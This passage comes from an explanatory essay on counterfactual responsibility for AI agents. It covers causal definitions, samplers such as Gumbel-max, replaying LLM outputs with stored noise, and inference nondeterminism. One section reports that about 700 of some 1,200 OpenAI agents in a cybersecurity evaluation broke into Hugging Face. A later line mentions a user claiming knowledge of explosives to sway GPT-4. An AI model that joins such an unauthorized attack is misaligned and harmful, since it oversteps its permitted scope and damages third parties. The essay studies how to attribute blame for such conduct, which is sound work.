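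Their experiments use Gumbel-max noise, which satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability. Roughly, a change of action can switch the outcome only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the actual outcome. For the coins, both outcomes are equally likely under either action, so the outcome cannot change, and the condition selects Model A. In the two-treatments case, death is more likely without treatment than with it, so a patient who died after treatment would also have died without it. Under this assumption, the system is therefore not to blame for any such death in a model that records only treatment and survival.

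*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) uses a different condition, noise monotonicity. Each variable's possible values are put in order, and a higher noise value must never lead to a lower value of the variable. De Lara's example makes the same assumption when it supposes that patients keep their rank. Noise monotonicity makes the counterfactuals identifiable, which counterfactual stability alone does not. When outcomes have more than two values, the analyst must also choose their order, and a different order can give a different answer.

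*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) notes that noise monotonicity restricts the counterfactuals a model can imply, but not the processes or policies it can represent. This makes the assumption convenient, but it also means that no behaviour of the agents could be evidence against it.

Even with the noise model fixed, definitions of causation can differ on cases where agents react to one another. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin sees which he chooses and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard picks the water, and the victim dies. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the poison had stayed there. But if the bodyguard had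 picked the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

Their own definition starts from a set of actions that together form a but-for cause. An action in this set belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the counterfactual world. Otherwise, it is only a background condition, or contingency. Under this definition, the bodyguard's choice is not a cause, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

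Triantafyllou and colleagues also revise the measure of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have done so a step later if he had not done it then. Two of his actions must change for the victim to live, so under Chockler and Halpern's approach his readiness to try again halves his responsibility, from 1 to ½. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not count contingencies that involve the agent's own actions, which restores his responsibility to 1. They also average over all the causes in which an agent takes part, with weights that the analyst chooses, whereas Chockler and Halpern use only the cause that gives the highest value.

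In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for the problems identified in the older definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, even though their actions and the noise model stayed the same. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. Finding all the causes is also slow, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search to find them before applying Chockler and Halpern's measure.

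Recent methods look for the source of failures among agents built on language models. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides responsibility using Shapley values from game theory, which average each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the group. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step under the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Like blameworthiness, this measure is an interventional comparison.

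*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with several corrected versions, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one rerun succeeds. When the later steps are random, a rerun can succeed by chance, so this method can count an irrelevant step as responsible. If each rerun has a 20% chance of success whatever happens at that step, five reruns will produce this error 67% of the time.

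### An attack with hundreds of participants

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. With so many participants, the attack would probably have succeeded without any particular one of them, in which case no single agent was a but-for cause.

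To see what the definitions imply, assume that the agents were interchangeable and that the attack succeeded if and only if at least m agents took part. This threshold is an assumption for illustration, not a finding about the incident. If n agents took part, n − m of the others must drop out before any one agent becomes decisive. Each agent's responsibility is therefore 1/(n − m + 1). For n=700:

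| Agents needed (m) | Each agent's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 700 | 1 |
| 699 | 1/2 |
| 600 | 1/101 |
| 350 | 1/351 |
| 1 | 1/700 |

These numbers add up to 700 if every agent was necessary and to 1 if any one agent would have been enough, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

An agent's blameworthiness depends on the probability it should have assigned to its participation being decisive. Suppose each agent expected the other 1,199 to join independently, each with probability 7/12. If the attack needs 700 agents, an agent's participation is decisive only when exactly 699 others join. The chance of that is about 2%, so each participant's blameworthiness is about 0.02. If the attack needs only 600 agents, each participant's blameworthiness is about one in a billion.

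Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same difficulty using the example of fishermen who together exhaust a fish stock. If each justifiably believes that the others will overfish whatever he does, each has almost no blameworthiness. They suggest treating the group as a single agent. The fishermen could jointly have fished less, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1, and Chockler and Halpern's measures may help divide it among the members. This approach suits the Hugging Face case well because one company was running all the agents and could have stopped them together.

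Engineers could in principle find the threshold m by rerunning a simulated attack in a closed environment with different numbers of agents. If the attack always fails with 599 agents and always succeeds with 600, m is 600, and every model that fits the results gives each of the 700 agents a responsibility of 1/101.

If the success rate instead rises gradually with the number of agents, the threshold may differ from one run to the next. Assuming monotonicity, meaning that adding agents never turns a success into a failure, engineers could read the curve as a distribution of thresholds. A 30% success rate with 400 agents would then mean that 400 are enough in 30% of contexts. But a rising average success rate doesn't establish monotonicity, because extra agents could still cause failures in some contexts.

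## Replaying an AI agent's own choices

Engineers who rerun a simulated attack with fewer agents usually give each run new random numbers. They learn how often such attacks succeed, but not whether one particular attack would have failed with fewer agents. They can often do better, because they can copy an AI agent, unlike a patient, and run the copy with the same random numbers and one part of its input changed.

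### A choice as a computation

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate code, called the sampler, picks one at random according to those probabilities. The agent's software then turns the finished text into an action, such as a prescription or a database query.

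The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, therefore describe a model's output as a draw from a distribution when the generator's state is left open, and as a deterministic function of the model's inputs once that state is fixed. In their code, two copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, start from the same seed and sample the same 40 tokens.

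In a structural causal model of the agent, the prompt is a cause of the choice and the random numbers are its noise. If both are recorded, we don't have to infer the noise. We can change the prompt, rerun the model with the same random numbers and see what the agent would have chosen.

Saving only the seed may not be enough to reuse the same randomness at each step. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, consider a model that says its favourite colour is blue, and ask how it would have continued had it said purple. If we restart the model after "purple" with the original seed, the random number that determined the first word of the original answer now determines the word after "purple". Their method instead stores the random number generator's state before every token and restores the matching one. In the software library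 PyTorch, each state takes up 16 integers, while the noise itself can take up one number for every token in the vocabulary.

### Same probabilities, different answers

The answer also depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers. Suppose an agent chooses between three tokens, a, b and c. Each has probability 1/3 under the actual prompt. Under an altered prompt, the probabilities are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The agent chose b, and we want to know whether it would also have chosen b under the altered prompt.

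One common method, cumulative sampling, divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a number u between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains u. The order of the segments does not affect the tokens' probabilities.

| Order of tokens | Segment for b, actual prompt | Segment for b, altered prompt | Probability that b stays b |
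|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b, a, c | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, u lies between 1/3 and 2/3 because the agent chose b, and only the lower half of that range falls in b's new segment. In the second row, all of b's old segment lies inside the new one. An observer who could only run the agent on each prompt and count its answers could not tell the two samplers apart. This is structural underdetermination again, but here someone can resolve it by reading the code. If the order is a, b, c, the agent would still have chosen b with a logged u of 0.4, but would have chosen c with a logged u of 0.6.

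Some samplers behave like Model B. Hydari and Iqbal's code lists the 50 most likely tokens in descending order of probability and draws a position in the list, so the random number selects a rank rather than a particular token. Suppose an agent approves a refund with probability 51% and refuses it with probability 49%, and a trivial change to the prompt swaps these figures. With the same random number, a sampler that selects by rank would pick the same rank again and reverse the agent's decision every time. Cumulative sampling in a fixed order would change the decision only 2% of the time.

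Many researchers prefer Gumbel-max sampling, which does not depend on the order. The sampler draws a separate number u for each token, converts it into noise g = −log(−log u), adds g to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Because the noise has a Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token as often as its probability requires. In the example, the altered prompt rules out a and multiplies the probabilities of b and c by 1.5, which adds the same amount to both totals. If the sampler originally picked b, b's total is still higher than c's, so it picks b again with probability 1.

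*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses the same reasoning to prove that Gumbel-max satisfies counterfactual stability. Triantafyllou and colleagues had to assume that this condition held in the world when they assigned responsibility among several agents, but a language model's sampler can satisfy it because of how it is programmed.

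Other samplers besides Gumbel-max are also stable, so stability alone does not determine which sampler to use. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) show that Gumbel-max is the only possibility if there are more than two tokens and the sampler gives each one a fixed score, adds independent noise from a single distribution, and picks the highest total. They take this assumption about the sampler from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, and say they justify it mainly by precedent.

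Specialists can disagree about which sampler a program uses. Hydari and Iqbal explain PyTorch's sampling function as cumulative sampling, while Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, state that PyTorch's default sampler implements Gumbel-max. The difference doesn't matter in ordinary use, because both methods give the same output probabilities.

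### Inferring the noise afterwards

If nobody stored the random numbers, we can still infer which values were likely. Ravfogel and colleagues do this for Gumbel-max sampling, which picks the token with the highest total of model score plus noise. For each token in an existing text, they draw a plausible total, then draw totals for all the other tokens the model could have picked, from distributions truncated to stay below the first total. They subtract the model's scores to get the noise, which they reuse in the counterfactual run.

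The result is a probability. Suppose an agent approved a refund, which it had a 60% chance of doing, and an altered prompt would have made that chance 50%. Under Gumbel-max, there is a 5/6 chance that it would still have approved the refund with the altered prompt. If we don't know the sampler, the chance could be anything from 1/6 to 5/6. If we have the sampler's code and the stored state of the random number generator, we can determine whether the agent would have approved it.

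### Experiments with shared noise

Chatzi and colleagues tried their method on two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Ministral. In one example, Llama 3 had written a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and eventually loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. With new random numbers, the story departed from the original within a few words. With the original random numbers, it matched the original for longer before diverging, and Maeve was reunited with her lost love. So the captain's name affected the ending, even though it seems irrelevant to the plot.

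They also took responses to 2,000 questions and replaced one random token in each, once in the first half and once in the second. The continuations were closer to the original text with stored noise than with new noise, though this effect was weaker with cumulative sampling than with Gumbel-max.

In a third experiment, the researchers asked the models to invent census records and then changed each fictional person's sex or race. In Llama 3's records, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. Comparing median incomes would have missed this, because the medians for men and women in the original records were identical. The experiment avoids one difficulty with counterfactual fairness, because an experimenter can change the word "male" in a prompt far more easily than a person's sex.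 But it covers only 114 invented people, and the share of them whose income changes depends on the sampler, although the average change over many runs does not.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, and altered other models to try to make them more truthful or better at following instructions. Then they had the original models continue 500 sentences from Wikipedia, inferred the noise, and used it to generate what the altered models would have written. If an alteration affected only its target, nearly all of these sentences would have stayed the same. The edits of single facts were the most precise, but even they changed the text by 10–15%, measured by edit distance. Of 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, 45.4% still mentioned Paris after the edit. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the technique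 as a writing tool, with the recovered noise controlling how closely new text follows a reference text.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues use shared noise to compare models. If two models answer the same exam questions with the same random numbers, neither gets luckier draws than the other. Sharing the numbers doesn't change the average difference between their scores, but estimating it takes fewer samples, up to 75% fewer when the models are similar.

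Shared noise can also change which model ranks first. In the paper's example, three models each answer two prompts. Each prompt has two possible answers, and users prefer one of them. A model's win rate is how often its answer beats another model's.

| Model | Chance of the preferred answer (prompt 1, prompt 2) | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40%, 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
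| 2 | 48%, 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50%, 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 3 is best with separate noise, and Model 1 is best with shared noise. The ranking of real models also differed between the two types of noise. When GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first with a compressed copy of itself under separate noise, but ranked first alone under shared noise.

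A win rate depends on the coupling for the same reason that expected benefit does. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage under separate noise may not be genuine, but shared noise is also a coupling that the evaluator chose. With only two possible answers, wins minus losses does not depend on the coupling, just as benefit minus harm does not. Ranking the three models by wins minus losses puts Model 1 first under either kind of noise.

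### Whether the sampler should affect the verdict

Suppose two hospitals use the same language model to choose treatments, but one lists the tokens in the order a, b, c and the other in the order b, a, c. Both systems choose b, the patients do badly, and investigators ask whether a warning in the prompt would have changed the choice. With the probabilities from the three-token case, it would have done so half the time in the first hospital and never in the second. The two systems respond to warnings the same way in every test, and nobody at either hospital thought about the order of the tokens.

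The actual sampler is the right one to use for working out what would have happened in this case, because it is part of the machine that made the choice, just as a bomb's wiring is part of what determines which switch sets it off. Ravfogel and colleagues prefer to avoid cumulative sampling because its counterfactuals depend on an arbitrary order. That is a good reason for a designer to choose another sampler, but it doesn't justify treating a system as if it used Gumbel-max when it did not.

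The sampler is irrelevant to judging how well the system responds to warnings. The warning left the probability of b at 1/2 or less in both hospitals, and anyone deciding whether to keep using the system should look at that probability. The sampler is also irrelevant to comparing how much blame the two systems deserve, unless we accept that the way a system's vocabulary is numbered can make it more blameworthy.

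Letting a legal dispute depend on the sampler would also invite abuse. A company could install a sampler that changes its choice as rarely as possible, then truthfully argue that the missing warning often made no difference. No test of the system's outputs would reveal this. Courts could reduce the problem by accepting only a sampler the company had documented before the incident.

The sampler matters less when the model gives one action nearly all the probability. If the harmful action has a probability of 99% under the actual prompt and 1% under the altered one, then with any sampler, at least 98 in 99 of the agent's harmful choices would have been different under the altered prompt.

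### Why deployed models give different answers

Replay requires the model to compute the same probabilities each time, and commercial services often don't. The simplest test is to set the temperature, which controls the sampler's randomness, to zero. The sampler then always picks the most likely token and uses no random numbers, but the same prompt can still produce different responses.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token then builds on a different text. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company,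 identified this dependence on batch size as the main cause of varying responses to the same prompt. The company rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, and got 1,000 identical responses from the model Qwen3-8B. The change reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%.

Other remedies are designed to add less overhead. LLM-42 generates text quickly, checks it with a fixed procedure and redoes any part that fails, so the overhead falls mostly on requests that need to be reproducible. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps standard routines but fixes the size and layout of each batch.

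Above temperature zero, rounding also affects where the boundaries between tokens fall. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of hardware and found that they varied noticeably between runs when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The coupling also matters most when the options are about equally likely. Agents tend to produce long outputs, which are also harder to reproduce, according to earlier research cited in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

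Investigators can guard against this by replaying the original prompt first. If the copy doesn't reproduce the recorded output, they can't tell whether a different choice under the altered prompt comes from the alteration or from rounding. They can also check how close the top two tokens' scores were at each step, because rounding can change which token ranks first only when the scores are nearly equal.

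### Where replay stops

Suppose the hospital's system gave treatment 2 to a patient who was allergic to it, and the patient died. His family asks whether he would have lived if his chart had mentioned the allergy. Investigators add the allergy to the chart and replay the system's choice. If it chooses treatment 2 again, he would have died anyway. If it chooses treatment 1, they still need to know how he would have responded to treatment 1, which they cannot learn from the system's records.

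The same problem arises with an agent that uses software tools. Hydari and Iqbal recommend replaying an agent with recorded tool outputs, so that a changed web page or database does not spoil the comparison. This works until the agent makes a different tool call. If it searched for one drug in the actual run but searches for another in the replay, the log has no result for the second search. Someone must then run that search on a saved copy of the database or guess the result.

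When the whole environment is a simulation, investigators can store all the noise. They can then restore it, replace the agent's action with the default, and rerun the simulation. Comparing the utilities of the two runs gives the harm. Likewise, in the two-server example from the discussion of intention, an engineer who can restore the load balancer's hidden coin only has to change the agent's decision and see whether the original file moves.

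The simulation must use the same random numbers for the same events in every run. If treatment 2 triggers a simulated allergy test that uses one extra random number, every later event in that run gets the number meant for the next event. Giving each event its own random number generator prevents this.

Harm to a simulated patient can be calculated exactly, but the result may not apply to real patients. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, and a programmer writes a simulation to match. She draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 for each patient, and untreated patients live if u is below 0.5. If treated patients live when u is below 0.8, the treatment harms nobody. If they live when u is above 0.2, the treatment kills the 20% of patients with u below 0.2, all of whom would have lived without it. Both programs match the trial,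 so the harm calculated from either one only reflects the coupling the programmer chose between each patient's treated and untreated outcomes.

Outside a simulation, replaying the agent helps with some verdicts and not others:

| Question about the agent | Does replay answer it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Would it have acted differently without a certain instruction? | Yes | Nothing |
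| Would it have acted differently if told that the outcome was guaranteed? | Yes | Evidence that the message changed nothing else |
| Did its action raise the risk of death? | No | Death rates under each action |
| Did its action cause this death? | No | The cause of death, or a coupling |
| How much harm did its action do? | No | The patient's outcome under the default action |

Behavioural intention depends on the answer to the second question. Reusing the stored noise rules out chance as the reason for a changed response, but the message may still alter how the agent understands the request. This may have happened when a user told GPT-4 that he already knew how to make explosives. For the third question, many runs with new random numbers are more useful than one exact replay. In the last two rows, the calculation sets the agent's action directly, so the random numbers behind its choice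 have no effect.

Replay also helps to trace a failure through a group of agents. In *CausalFlow*, a rerun can succeed by chance after a step is changed, and the step is then wrongly blamed for the failure. Replay rules this out if every later agent and tool reuses its stored noise, because changing a step that has no influence on them then leaves the failure unchanged.

Replaying an agent's choice requires records that few operators keep. Hydari and Iqbal advise logging the full text the model received, its output, the action the software extracted from that output, tool results, and any retries or safety checks. To answer counterfactual questions, an operator would also need the exact version of the model, the sampler's code and settings, the state of the random number generator before each token, and details of the hardware and batch. The generator states take up little space. Access to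 the model is a bigger obstacle. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI lets customers set a seed and gives them a code that helps them notice such changes, but a hospital that rents a model can't rerun a version the provider has withdrawn, so the family's expert would have to ask the provider to rerun it.
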